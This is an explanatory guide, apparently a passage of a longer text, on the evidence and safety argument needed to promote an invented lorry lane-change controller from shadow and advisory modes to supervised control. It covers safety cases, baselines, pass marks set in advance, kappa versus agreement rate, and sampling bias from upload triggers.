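# Evidence for moving a driving controller from advice to supervised control

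## What the shadow, advisory and supervised stages are

A driving controller is software that uses data from a vehicle's cameras, radar and other sensors to work out what the vehicle should do next, such as stay in lane, brake or overtake. Developers can run this software on public roads well before they let it drive. In shadow mode, it silently logs what it would have done while someone drives. In advisory mode, it suggests manoeuvres to the driver, who accepts or refuses them. In supervised control, it carries out manoeuvres itself while a person watches, ready to step in. The decision to move a controller from one stage to the next is called a promotion.

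The promotion from advice to supervised control is the hard one because the software can then move the vehicle without a person approving each move. Most of the evidence for that step has to come from the shadow and advisory stages, where this never happened. Developers can collect a lot of data in both stages at little added risk, but the amount of data alone doesn't show whether the promotion is justified.

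In this fictional example, with invented figures, a company has built a controller that changes lanes for lorries on motorways. The controller ran in shadow mode for 2,000,000 km while ordinary lorry drivers drove. The logs contain 100,000 decision points, where the company compares the controller's choice (the shadow decision) with what the driver did (the production decision). The two matched at 97% of decision points (the agreement rate) and differed at the other 3,000. The company then switched the controller to advisory mode, in which it made 40,000 suggestions. Drivers accepted 92% of them (the acceptance rate) and did not accept the other 3,200. The company now wants the controller to change lanes by itself under a driver's supervision.

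The "operator" is the human who drives during the shadow and advisory stages. Once the controller drives, the same human is called the "supervisor".

| | Shadow mode | Advisory mode | Supervised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator, or software already in service | The operator, after seeing a suggestion | The controller, unless the supervisor overrides it |
| Who acts | The operator, or software already in service | The operator | The controller |
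| Who is responsible | The operator | The operator | The supervisor |
| What data the stage produces | Pairs of decisions, with the outcome of only the production decision | Suggestions, the operator's answers, and what followed | Manoeuvres by the controller, their outcomes, and the supervisor's interventions |

### Shadow mode

Tesla described shadow mode in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018. The company wrote that features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls", and it compared them with both Autopilot, its driver-assistance system already in service, and its customers' driving. The production decision can therefore come from software or a person, though in the invented lorries it always comes from the driver.

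The driving software can be physically disconnected from the vehicle's controls. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich with a "measurement driving" mode that electronically cuts off the interfaces to the actuators (the parts that steer, brake and accelerate) but leaves the sensors and computers running. The software can then process real traffic in what the team calls ghost mode. Shadow kilometres carry little risk because the software's errors cannot affect how the vehicle drives.

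The idea has two origins, safety validation and product development, which lead to different uses of the data. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed testing automation virtually in field operation to validate its safety. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) developed the method, in which a virtual vehicle runs in parallel with the real one on real sensor data. Tesla, which came to the idea from product development, announced in 2016 that its software would, without taking any action, log its false positives (times it would have acted needlessly) and false negatives (times it would have failed to act). In the later letter, the company mostly presented shadow mode as a way to develop its system more efficiently than a small test fleet would allow.

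Much of the research literature follows Tesla in using shadow mode to gather training data. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first to propose selecting data this way on mass-produced cars, and discusses shadow mode as one of several filters for finding unusual cases. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats it as a source of training signals, built from the real environment and human drivers' decisions. Both uses are sensible, but neither requires the controller to make good decisions, since a bad decision may be the example the training team wants. A company could therefore run a very large shadow programme for training and still collect little evidence on whether to promote the controller.

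Daniel Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, wrote in May 2019 that neither regulators nor technical bodies had yet set specifications or standards for shadow mode. Its name also varies, and "silent testing" in Wang's title and "ghost mode" in Munich mean much the same thing. The term "shadow driving" can mislead, because some writers use it for the opposite case, in which the system drives and the human follows along. A figure for kilometres of "shadow driving" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was driving.

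### Advisory mode

In advisory mode, the controller's output goes to a person but still does not control the vehicle. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar role, the "Advisor", which offers alerts, prompts and suggestions, such as a spoken prompt to merge left, but has no direct control of the vehicle. The paper distinguishes an Advisor from a "Co-Pilot", which shares steering, braking or speed control with the human, and a "Guardian", which takes over in emergencies.

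For advisory mode to provide evidence, the system must record the driver's response to each prompt. In the invented lorries, the display proposes a lane change, the driver accepts or refuses, and a driver who accepts also does the steering. In a hybrid design, the vehicle could steer itself across once the driver presses a button, so the human still authorises each manoeuvre but the software performs it. Data from such a system would include a record of how well the controller executes a lane change, which the invented company's data lack.

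Neither shadow mode nor advisory mode has a meaningful place on the usual scale of driving automation, which comes from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy by the engineering society SAE International. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who performs the dynamic driving task. This is SAE's term for the real-time work of driving, as distinct from choosing a destination or departure time. The taxonomy excludes systems that inform, alert or warn a driver about hazards, because they automate no part of that task and leave the driver's role unchanged. Its wording doesn't cover suggested manoeuvres, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a lorry driver who accepts a suggestion still does all of the driving.

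### Supervised control

Supervised control does have a place on the scale. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system both steers and manages speed on a sustained basis, but the driver must still watch for objects and events, respond to them, and supervise the system. Under SAE International's definition, supervising includes monitoring the feature, responding to its inappropriate actions, and completing whatever part of the driving it does not do. SAE also discourages loose use of the word "control", which has different meanings in law and in engineering. In "supervised control" it means only that the controller carries out the manoeuvres. The invented lorry controller would be Level 2 if it managed both speed and steering on a sustained basis, and Level 1 if it managed only steering.

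Each feature also has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include road type, weather, time of day, geography and traffic. One of SAE's examples is an adaptive cruise control for access-controlled freeways in fair weather. A feature has only one domain, however many variables define it, and it will work as designed only when all of them are within bounds. The invented controller's makers would therefore have to specify more than "motorways", including the speeds, weather and traffic levels, and whether the domain includes roadworks.

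The human stays responsible throughout. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 system need not warn anyone of a problem. The person is supposed to notice it and prevent a crash, and in practice is often presumed responsible for any crash that happens. Koopman prefers to call this person a "supervisor" rather than a "driver", because overseeing automation is very different from steering a vehicle. SAE keeps "driver", and assigns the role by what the design expects of the person, regardless of what the person is actually doing. For example, someone who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control is engaged is still the driver.

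Road testing with a safety driver looks almost identical to supervised control from the outside, because in both cases a person sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong. The difference is the product that the developer intends to build. A finished Level 4 system needs no human to intervene within its operational design domain, and SAE International states that a feature designed for this does not drop to Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it during trials. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers test-driver training and road testing of Level 3 to 5 prototypes, but not testing of Level 1 and 2 features.

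Koopman doubts how far this distinction can be relied on. The difference lies in the manufacturer's intention, so an observer cannot determine it from the technology. Many US state laws apply only from Level 3 upwards, which gives companies a strong incentive to declare their systems Level 2. Koopman (2021) had earlier argued, in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, that the levels reflect an engineer's view of the system more than the position of the person in the driving seat.

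For someone judging a promotion, the practical difference is mostly in who supervises. A safety driver, ideally trained for the role, supervises only during a test, while a Level 2 product is supervised by whoever is driving that day, for as long as the product is in use. The invented company wants working lorry drivers to supervise its controller on ordinary deliveries, so its request is for Level 2. If it were aiming at a driverless lorry, the same software, person and cab would count as a Level 4 test vehicle, and different rules might apply.

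### What promotion changes

Engineers call a test open loop when the controller's outputs do not affect what happens next, and closed loop when they do. Shadow mode is open loop. Write *s* for the situation at some moment (the lorry's lane and speed, the gaps around it), *h*(*s*) for what the human driver does in that situation and *c*(*s*) for what the controller would do. The next situation depends on the present one, on the action *a* that the lorry takes, and on everything other road users do, *e*:

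*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*, *e*)

In shadow mode, *a* = *h*(*s*) at every step, and the system only logs *c*(*s*). The invented company's comparison of the two choices at 100,000 decision points therefore covers only situations that human driving produced. After promotion, *a* = *c*(*s*) unless the supervisor intervenes, and the controller must handle situations that its own driving produces. The 97% is an average over the human's situations, and no simple correction converts it to an average over the controller's.

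Suppose the invented controller tends to start its lane changes two seconds later than drivers do. The shadow logs show this as small, scattered disagreements, each of which ends when the driver changes lanes at the usual time. Once the controller is driving, the lorry changes lanes late, so it gets closer to the slow vehicle ahead, has to brake, and must then find a gap in a lane of faster traffic. Experienced drivers mostly avoid this situation, so the logs contain few examples of how the controller behaves in it. Wang encountered the same problem with sensor data, which record the surroundings of the vehicle that is really driving and no longer directly fit a virtual vehicle once the two have diverged.

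Advisory mode closes the loop part of the way. When a driver accepts a suggestion, the controller has helped to create the next situation. When the driver refuses, the situation that would have followed never occurs, and if drivers are any good at refusing, the missing situations will include many of the worst ones. A closed loop does not have to involve the public, though. The Munich team runs its complete software in a closed-loop simulation before any road test, and in its autonomous mode on public roads it limits speed, acceleration and steering rate and lets the safety driver override by hand. (*EDGAR* also uses "open-loop" in a narrower sense, for a mathematical model of the vehicle that predicts 20 seconds of motion without any correction from measurements.)

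The human's role also changes. Huang and colleagues describe supervisory control as one in which the human mainly monitors and intervenes, rather than acting continuously. In shadow mode, the operator is driving and may not know that the controller is there. In advisory mode, the operator is still driving but also has a specific question to answer. If the operator does nothing, the lorry stays in its lane in advisory mode but changes lanes under supervised control. The invented company therefore misses a suggestion if a driver in advisory mode is inattentive, but loses its only check on a bad manoeuvre if a supervisor is. The 92% acceptance rate came from people who were already driving when each suggestion appeared. It does not measure how quickly the same people would notice a lane change that they had not been asked about, and Koopman objects that people get worse at this kind of watching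 as the automation gets better.

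## Stating the claim and the thresholds in advance

Before a controller starts driving, its developer needs both data and an argument that the step is safe. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) report that Tesla uses more than 200 triggers in shadow mode to find its neural networks' inaccuracies. They add that moving from silent testing to actual operation also requires a safety argument, and that Tesla gives no further information about its argument. Such an argument has to begin with a claim that evidence could disprove.

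### Writing the claim

"The controller is ready" is too vague to test. For the invented lorries, a testable version might read:

> Under supervised control, version 4.2 of the lane-change software causes no more harm per kilometre than the same fleet does with the controller in advisory mode. This claim applies to motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, at 60 to 90 km/h, outside roadworks, snow and fog, with company drivers who have passed the two-day supervision course.

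The version number matters because a driving system's own decisions affect how often it meets hazardous events. In *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren raise this problem for a design method that relies on the rates of such events. They consider it unclear how well the method could support the release of a specific version without considerable closed-loop data from that version. The same doubt would apply to the invented company if it updated its software halfway through the 2,000,000 km. It would have to show that the update did not affect lane-change decisions, or count only the kilometres driven after it.

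The claim should also state the operational design domain, for a similar reason. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, argues that developers should do much of their full-system testing on the deployment route. It would not accept tests in Greenwich and Coventry as grounds for approving a route in Milton Keynes where the system had never run. Motorways vary less than town streets, so the invented company can probably generalise further from its tests, but not from daytime driving on flat motorways to night driving in the hills.

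The claim includes the supervision course because the drivers are part of what keeps the lorry safe. If the company later shortens the course or hires agency drivers who haven't taken it, the claim won't cover drivers who haven't completed the full course.

The words "per kilometre" also matter, because a controller that halves the risk of each lane change but changes lanes twice as often has the same risk per kilometre as before. A company that reported only the risk per lane change would appear to have made its lorries safer.

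### Why a competent controller is not enough

Promotion to supervised control needs a claim about the controller and its supervisor together. Showing that the controller is competent, meaning that it seldom chooses a dangerous manoeuvre, is not enough, because even a good controller may be dangerous if the supervisor has stopped watching. An attentive supervisor may also keep a mediocre controller safe.

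Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out an argument of this kind for test vehicles. They treat the vehicle and the human as one combined system, and they divide the claim into three parts:

- The supervisor is alert and responds to a failure in time.
- The supervisor's response deals with the failure adequately.
- The software fails in ways, and at a rate, that a human can supervise.

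In its simplest form, the danger that remains is a product:

*D* = *λ* × *m*

Here *λ* is the rate at which the controller makes dangerous errors, and *m* is the share of those errors that the supervisor misses or mishandles. But *m* can rise as *λ* falls, because people watch less closely as the automation gets better.

Suppose an early version of the invented controller would make 100 dangerous lane changes per million km, ones that force another road user to brake hard or swerve. Supervisors fail to correct 5% of them, which leaves 5 per million km. A later version would make only 25, but its supervisors have grown used to having little to correct and miss 30%, which leaves 7.5. The lorry has become more dangerous even though the controller makes a quarter as many dangerous lane changes, and evidence about the controller alone would show only the improvement.

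A controller may eventually err so rarely that even an inattentive supervisor is enough. The risky period comes before that, and a controller that has just done well in advisory mode could easily still be in it.

### Choosing the baseline

"No more harm" has no meaning until the company says what it is comparing the controller with. At least four comparisons are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same controller.

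Figures are easiest to find for the average driver. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), published jointly by eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel, used average human driving performance as the baseline for Level 3 and 4 systems. The case for this baseline is that any system that beats it would reduce harm if it replaced average driving. But the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, and often all kinds of road, so a professional lorry driver on a motorway may already do much better.

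An attentive, competent driver is a stricter comparison, and closer to what people seem to expect of a machine. If a lorry hits a car that any careful driver would have seen, few people will excuse it because drunk drivers hit more cars. But nobody keeps a crash record for drivers who are always attentive, so the company would have to model such a driver and justify the model. Using this baseline could also block a controller that would reduce harm, since real drivers are not always attentive.

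The fleet's present record covers the same drivers, routes, lorries and loads that the controller would take over. But a single fleet has few serious crashes to count, and a fleet with a poor record sets itself an easy target.

When the lorries already have some automation or advice, the right comparison is the software they currently run. This applies to the invented company, because if it decides against supervised control, its lorries will keep running the controller in advisory mode. Suppose drivers made 8 dangerous lane changes per million km before the controller was installed and make 5 with its suggestions. If supervised control produced 6, that would be better than driving without the controller but worse than advisory mode.

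For this reason, the invented claim uses the fleet in advisory mode as its baseline. I would not trust that baseline alone, because its record is short and drivers may behave unusually well while they try out a new display.

The company should therefore also require the controller to do no worse than the national record for lorries on motorways, a record that a single unusual year or an unusually bad fleet cannot change much.

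### Choosing the risk criterion

Choosing a baseline doesn't settle how to add up harm. A positive risk balance requires total harm to be lower with the system than without it. This is attractive because people want fewer deaths and injuries, and the balance can in principle be expressed as a number. The invented claim uses a slightly weaker form, "no more harm", which also allows the totals to be equal.

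A net reduction in collisions can hide an increase for one group of road users. A controller could prevent ten collisions with cars but cause five with motorcyclists. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against relying on the total alone and discusses avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups, as the Law Commission recommended in 2022. Koopman (2024) adds that multiplying a near-zero probability by a catastrophic consequence gives an unreliable figure, and that a design team has no obvious way to quantify the harm of blocking a fire engine.

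The other common criterion, absence of unreasonable risk, requires the risk from each hazard to stay below the level that society would accept in the circumstances, regardless of the system's benefits elsewhere. This is closer to how regulators act after the fact. In another presentation, Koopman (2024) points out that recalls address specific faults, such as rolling through stop signs or braking for no reason, rather than net risk. The criterion's weakness is that deciding what is "unreasonable" takes judgement, and a system could pass on every listed hazard while many small risks, or an unlisted one, increased the total risk.

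The two criteria fail in different cases, so a company can sensibly require both. A convenient way to combine them is to use what Koopman calls a "safety constraint", a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or other aspects of the system. The invented company would show that total harm does not rise, with the added constraint that the danger to motorcyclists does not rise either.

### A safety case for the supervised stage

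ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid claim" that developers have made the vehicle safe for a given feature in a given environment. In practice, developers start with the main claim, list the hazards that could make it false, write a sub-claim for each hazard, and attach the evidence. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, guidance from the University of York, offers argument patterns that they can adapt.

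It helps to write down what would refute each sub-claim as well. Without that, a team can file every result as support. A first draft for the invented lorries might look like this:

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry pulls out in front of a faster vehicle | The controller rarely chooses an unsafe gap | Shadow disagreements, refused suggestions | Dangerous choices above the limit, or a cluster with one cause |
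| The controller's late moves create situations that drivers avoid | The controller handles situations of its own making | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | More conflicts in closed loop than the shadow logs predict |
| The supervisor doesn't notice an error | Trained drivers notice in time, including late in a shift | Tests with planted errors | Too many misses, or misses that increase over the shift |
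| The supervisor notices but reacts badly | Drivers can override the controller without losing their lane | Track tests of the override | An override that acts late, or a lorry that swerves |
| The controller runs outside its domain | It hands back control before roadworks, snow or fog | Logs and tests at the domain's edges | Any lane change by the controller in roadworks |

An argument can fail even when all its evidence is accurate. Ullrich and colleagues describe how Waymo, the robotaxi company, checks its safety case from the top down, to see whether the arguments and acceptance criteria are reasonable, and from the bottom up, to see whether the evidence is sound, representative and applicable. The invented company's 92% acceptance rate could pass the bottom-up check as a measurement but fail the top-down check if the company used it to support the sub-claim about drivers noticing errors.

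Some of the evidence for the claim will not be driving data. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, would base a deployment decision on testing, engineering rigour, operational feedback and a transparent safety culture together. For the lorries, the non-driving evidence would include records of how engineers analysed hazards and of whether drivers could report a problem without penalty.

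### What the standards require

The main standards help with parts of this case, but none fits a finished Level 2 lorry.

Two of them concern vehicles that don't depend on constant human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, sets out how to build and evaluate a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. This edition added lorries, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports. The standard explicitly excludes drivers' responsibilities, vigilance and ability to take over, which matter most here, though UL says portions may help with less automated vehicles. The standard's lists of things to consider, which UL calls non-exhaustive, would help the invented company check its table of hazards.

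ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers Level 3 and 4 features, including those on lorries. It guides developers from defining the feature and choosing risk acceptance criteria through to validation and monitoring in service, with worked examples of a quantitative risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not cover safety during development, and ISO has listed it for revision since December 2025. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* notes that two older standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on the safety of intended functions, were originally intended for human-driven vehicles. They are probably a closer fit for the lorry's hardware and software.

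The other two standards do assume that a human is watching, but only during tests. SAE J3018, the guidance introduced earlier on test-driver training and prototype road testing, is still current in its December 2020 edition. SAE International excludes data collection from the guidance but reminds users to keep auditable procedures and records good enough for investigating a crash. The invented company could borrow the approach to training, though its own supervisors will be delivering goods rather than running tests.

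BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), known as PAS 1881, is the most recent, published in March. It specifies what an operational safety case and the safety management system behind it must contain for tests and trials in the UK. The new edition adds requirements for route assessments, for the review and approval of safety cases, and for the robustness of any controls that override the automation. It also adds a method for prioritising responses to incidents and near misses. BSI says the aim is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this third criterion, a developer who has already beaten the baseline must still make any further improvement whose cost is not out of proportion to its benefit. ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) describes the specification as one for trials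 with a safety driver or operator, so PAS 1881 would suit a British trial of the lorry controller better than the controller's everyday use afterwards.

The remaining case is the working driver in a finished product, for which Koopman and Osyk are the most useful source. They suggest that an approach similar to theirs could serve for highly capable semi-autonomous production vehicles. Their three sub-claims can fill the gap that UL leaves, but a fleet operator will find the first one harder to support than a test team would, because the operator cannot put a second person in every cab. All four standards are separate from the question of whether the law permits the lorry on the road.

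### Why the thresholds come first

Suppose an engineer goes through the 3,000 disagreements in the invented shadow logs and excludes 2,000 that don't seem to count. In some, spray had covered a sensor. Others happened near roadworks, and in the rest the driver was arguably wrong. Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but together they leave 1,000 disagreements among 98,000 decision points and raise the agreement rate from 97% to 99% with no change in the software.

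Even an honest engineer can inflate the agreement rate by looking for reasons to exclude only the disagreements, because agreements that also happened in spray or near roadworks stay in the count. The remedy is to write each exclusion as a rule that a person could apply without knowing what the controller decided, such as "discard any decision point with less than 95% of the radar data", and to apply it to agreements and disagreements alike.

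Slicing the data by weather, light, traffic or road type creates a similar opportunity. Suppose a controller is too dangerous in all 20 slices but has a 5% chance of passing the test in each by luck. If the slices are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that defines the domain after seeing where the controller passed will therefore often promote a bad controller in at least one slice. Stopping the trial on the first day that the figures look good also makes a lucky pass more likely, so the sheet also needs an end date or a fixed distance.

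A threshold set in advance can still be a poor one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that testers must state their hypotheses and define their criteria objectively, and warn that too loose a pass mark leads to false acceptance. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any adjustment. It passes, but the test doesn't show whether it was driving well or recklessly. Many of the lorry's 100,000 decision points are probably like this, with an empty lane and nothing to decide. The opposite mistake is a test that no vehicle could pass, such as one where a car cuts in too close for any lorry to brake in time.

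Li and colleagues also tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a hard test did not guarantee passing an easier one, although testers usually assume it does. The invented company therefore can't test only in dense traffic and assume that its controller will handle light traffic.

Another difficulty is that the company already knows its agreement and acceptance rates. Any threshold it set for them now would be suspect, because it could simply choose 95% and 90%. But nobody has yet rated how dangerous the 3,000 disagreements or the 40,000 suggestions were, or tested the supervisors, so the company can still set honest thresholds for those. If it later has to change one, it should record the date and the reason, and test the new threshold on fresh data.

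### A threshold sheet for the invented lorries

The pass marks should follow from the claim. The baseline fleet makes 5 dangerous lane changes per million km. If supervisors miss or mishandle at most 10% of the controller's dangerous errors, the controller can make at most 50 per million km, because 50 × 10% = 5. Over the 2,000,000 km of shadow driving, this allows 100 dangerous choices. The company halves this to 50 because the controller's driving will create situations that aren't in the logs.

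All the figures below are invented. The sheet applies to version 4.2 and the domain in the claim, with separate results for darkness, rain, dense traffic and the approaches to junctions.

| Kind of evidence | What the company measures | Pass mark | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow comparison | Danger in the 3,000 disagreements, rated by two reviewers who don't know which choice was the controller's | At most 50 dangerous controller choices, none of them towards a motorcyclist | Correct the software and start again with the new version |
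| Counterfactual estimate | Dangerous lane changes per million km had the controller acted without a supervisor | Upper 95% confidence limit of 50 or less | Keep the controller in advisory mode and test further in closed loop |
| Operators' acceptance | Drivers' answers to the suggestions that reviewers rate as dangerous | Drivers refused at least 90%; no pass mark for overall acceptance | Investigate automation bias before any supervisor test |
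| Exposure | Distance driven in each slice | A minimum calculated beforehand from the baseline rate | Remove the slice from the domain |
| Supervisor tests | Planted errors that drivers miss or mishandle, early and late in a shift | Upper 95% confidence limit of 10% or less | Change the training or the alerts and test different drivers |
| Authorities' requirements | Written approval, or confirmation that the lorry needs none | In hand for this version and domain | No supervised driving on public roads |
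| First supervised kilometres | Dangerous lane changes and injuries | No injury from a controller's lane change, and no more than 5 dangerous ones per million km | Return to advisory mode |

The claim is about harm, but the sheet uses counts of dangerous lane changes because injuries are too rare to count at this stage. Li and colleagues stress the difference between a violation that testers observe and a risk that they infer from a substitute measure. The company assumes that injuries rise and fall with dangerous lane changes, and the safety case needs to state this assumption separately. The assumption could be wrong if, for example, the controller forces fewer drivers to brake but at higher speeds.

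The supervisor tests also need a realistic rate of errors. At the shadow pass mark, the controller would make one dangerous choice every 40,000 km, so a driver who covers 120,000 km a year would meet about three a year. Drivers in a simulator session with an error every ten minutes would be much more alert than that driver.

Finally, a good result on one threshold should not make up for a bad one on another, even though the formula seems to allow twice the permitted miss rate if the controller makes half the permitted errors. Supervisors miss a larger share of errors partly because errors are rarer, so the company would be relying on a miss rate that may still be rising.

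## Comparing shadow decisions with production decisions

In shadow mode, the invented company's controller matched the drivers at 97% of decision points. That figure depends on how the company logged the two decisions, which moments it counted, and how similar two decisions had to be to match. It doesn't show whether the controller or the driver was right when they differed.

### Logging both decisions

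The log has to record the controller's decisions and the driver's actions on the same clock. A car travelling 40 km/h faster than the lorry ahead gains 11 metres on it every second. If the two records are half a second apart, the gap behind the lorry could look five or six metres longer or shorter than the one the driver saw in the mirror. The company should also log both when the sensor took each reading and when the reading reached the controller. Otherwise, engineers may replay the data without the delays and assume the controller had information that it would have received too late.

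Explaining a disagreement requires more than the controller's final output. Su, who covered shadow mode for the Chinese trade outlet 42HOW, points out that shadow systems often infer the decision from the vehicle's trajectory, so a fault in the steering software can look like bad judgement. The invented company can avoid this by logging the decision directly ("move left, behind the white van"), along with the objects the controller detected and the movements it predicted. This logging must not disturb the controller. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), which collects the reasoning of rule-based planners as training data, records each planner's internal state without changing how it computes a path.

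Su also writes that some manufacturers would need an extra chip to run shadow software. Putting one in every car would be too expensive, so they will probably equip only a few vehicles, which can skew the data. If the invented company fitted loggers only to its newest lorries and gave those lorries to its best drivers, its 2,000,000 km would not represent the fleet.

The driver's decision is harder to log, because no instrument records when a driver makes up their mind. The company has to use the indicator or the first turn of the steering wheel. After that, the sensors also pick up the manoeuvre, and the controller may choose a lane change only because the lorry is already crossing the line. The company should therefore ignore anything the controller decides after the driver starts to act. But the company will then record a controller that would have moved two seconds later than the driver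 as one that would have stayed in lane. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) describes a "Shadow System" that captures the driver's and the vehicle's control commands independently and looks for problems where they differ, but for a lane change the two are independent only until the driver moves the lorry.

### What counts as a decision point and as a match

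Under the invented company's rule, a decision point opens when the lorry comes within 100 metres of a slower vehicle ahead, or approaches a slip road where traffic may join. The comparison covers the next 10 seconds. No new decision point can open for 60 seconds, so that one slow overtake doesn't count several times. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver-monitoring alerts, uses a 60-second pause on each route.

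The rule for choosing which moments to compare must not depend on anyone changing lanes. Comparing only the moments when a driver changed lanes would be simpler, but it would miss the lane changes that only the controller would have made, which are probably the most dangerous kind. Drivers will also change lanes at moments that the rule misses, for example to give room to a broken-down car on the hard shoulder. The company should count these lane changes separately, because a large number would mean that the rule leaves out an important part of the job.

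In the invented data, a match means that within the 10-second window the controller and the driver both chose a lane change to the same side, or both stayed in their lane. Suppose that at 500 decision points the controller chose a lane change immediately and the driver made the same one after 12 seconds. Widening the window to 15 seconds would turn these disagreements into matches and raise the agreement rate from 97% to 97.5%, with no change in anyone's driving. If the company logs the time difference for every pair of decisions, other people can recalculate the rate with a different window.

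The rule also doesn't distinguish between the gaps that the driver and the controller chose. If the driver pulled out behind a car in the next lane and the controller would have pulled out in front of it, the rule counts the two decisions as a match, though perhaps only one was safe.

### Agreement rate, kappa and matched lane changes

The invented comparison has four possible results:

| | Controller changes lanes | Controller stays | Total |
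|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver changes lanes** | 2,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| **Driver stays** | 1,500 | 94,500 | 96,000 |
| **Total** | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The agreement rate is (2,500 + 94,500) / 100,000, or 97%. That is only one percentage point more than a controller that never changes lanes would score. Such a controller could not do the job, but it would score 96% because it would match the driver at all 96,000 points where the driver stayed in lane.

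Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the driver and the controller each changed lanes at their current rates but at unrelated moments. Each changes lanes at 4% of decision points and stays in its lane at the other 96%, so *p*ₑ = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

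The controller matched 2,500 of the driver's 4,000 lane changes, or 62.5%, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The driver also made 2,500 of the controller's 4,000 lane changes, which gives a precision of 62.5%. Recall and precision are equal here only because the driver and the controller changed lanes equally often.

The table below compares the invented controller with the one that never changes lanes and with a cautious one. The cautious controller changes lanes at only 1,000 of the points where the driver does, and never when the driver stays in the lane.

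| Measure | Invented controller | Never changes lanes | Cautious controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Driver's lane changes that it matches | 62.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Its own lane changes that the driver also made | 62.5% | None made | 100% |

The cautious controller has a much lower kappa than the invented one because it misses 3,000 of the driver's lane changes. But a missed lane change usually just delays a lorry behind a slow vehicle, whereas a lane change that no driver would have made can cause a crash. Anyone who ranked the two controllers by kappa could easily promote the more dangerous one. Kappa is useful for exposing an inflated agreement rate, but I would not require a controller to reach a minimum kappa.

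The agreement rate also depends on how much uneventful driving the logging rule includes. If the company logged ten times as many moments in which neither the driver nor the controller changed lanes, the agreement rate would rise to 99.7%. Kappa would rise only from 0.61 to 0.62, and recall would stay at 62.5%. Comparing two companies' agreement rates is therefore of little use unless both publish their logging rules.

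### How triggers bias the sample

A lorry can easily send a short record of every decision point, which is enough to fill in the four cells. People need the full camera and radar recordings to judge whether a decision was safe, but a fleet produces far too much of this data to upload. Developers therefore use triggers, which are rules for when a vehicle saves and sends a recording.

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, divide the triggers that depend only on the current data into three types. Rule-based triggers apply conditions to raw signals, such as a threshold for sudden deceleration. Semantic triggers respond to things that people can name, such as a motorcycle. Error-based triggers respond to a difference between expected and observed behaviour, and the researchers include shadow mode in this type.

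Tesla has used more than one type of trigger. Su reports that some of its 221 triggers had nothing to do with the driver. One fired when the radar detected an object that the camera had missed, and another when the box that the vision software draws around an object shook too much. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's AI chief, said in a 2021 talk that triggers would be hard to generate automatically, because general ones do not represent the ways the system fails. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports his example of entering and leaving tunnels, which a person has to recognise as a challenge.

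A trigger may also fire at a different rate from the one its designers intended. *TriDrive* set thresholds for three systems so that each would produce 20 alerts an hour on one set of drives. On the test drives, the same thresholds produced 9.4, 13.7 and 17.7 alerts an hour in manual driving, and the third system's rate rose to 24.8 with the automation engaged. If the invented fleet's uploads double in a month, the cause may be new routes or different drivers rather than a change in the controller.

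The larger problem is that triggers upload an unrepresentative set of moments. Suppose that the invented lorries upload every disagreement, plus every decision point where the lorry or a vehicle near it braked hard. The hard braking adds 1,000 recordings in which the driver and the controller agreed. The company also uploads one decision point in 50 at random. On average, it would get:

| | All decision points | Uploaded by triggers | Random 1 in 50 |
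|---|---|---|---|
| Both change lanes | 2,500 | 100 | 50 |
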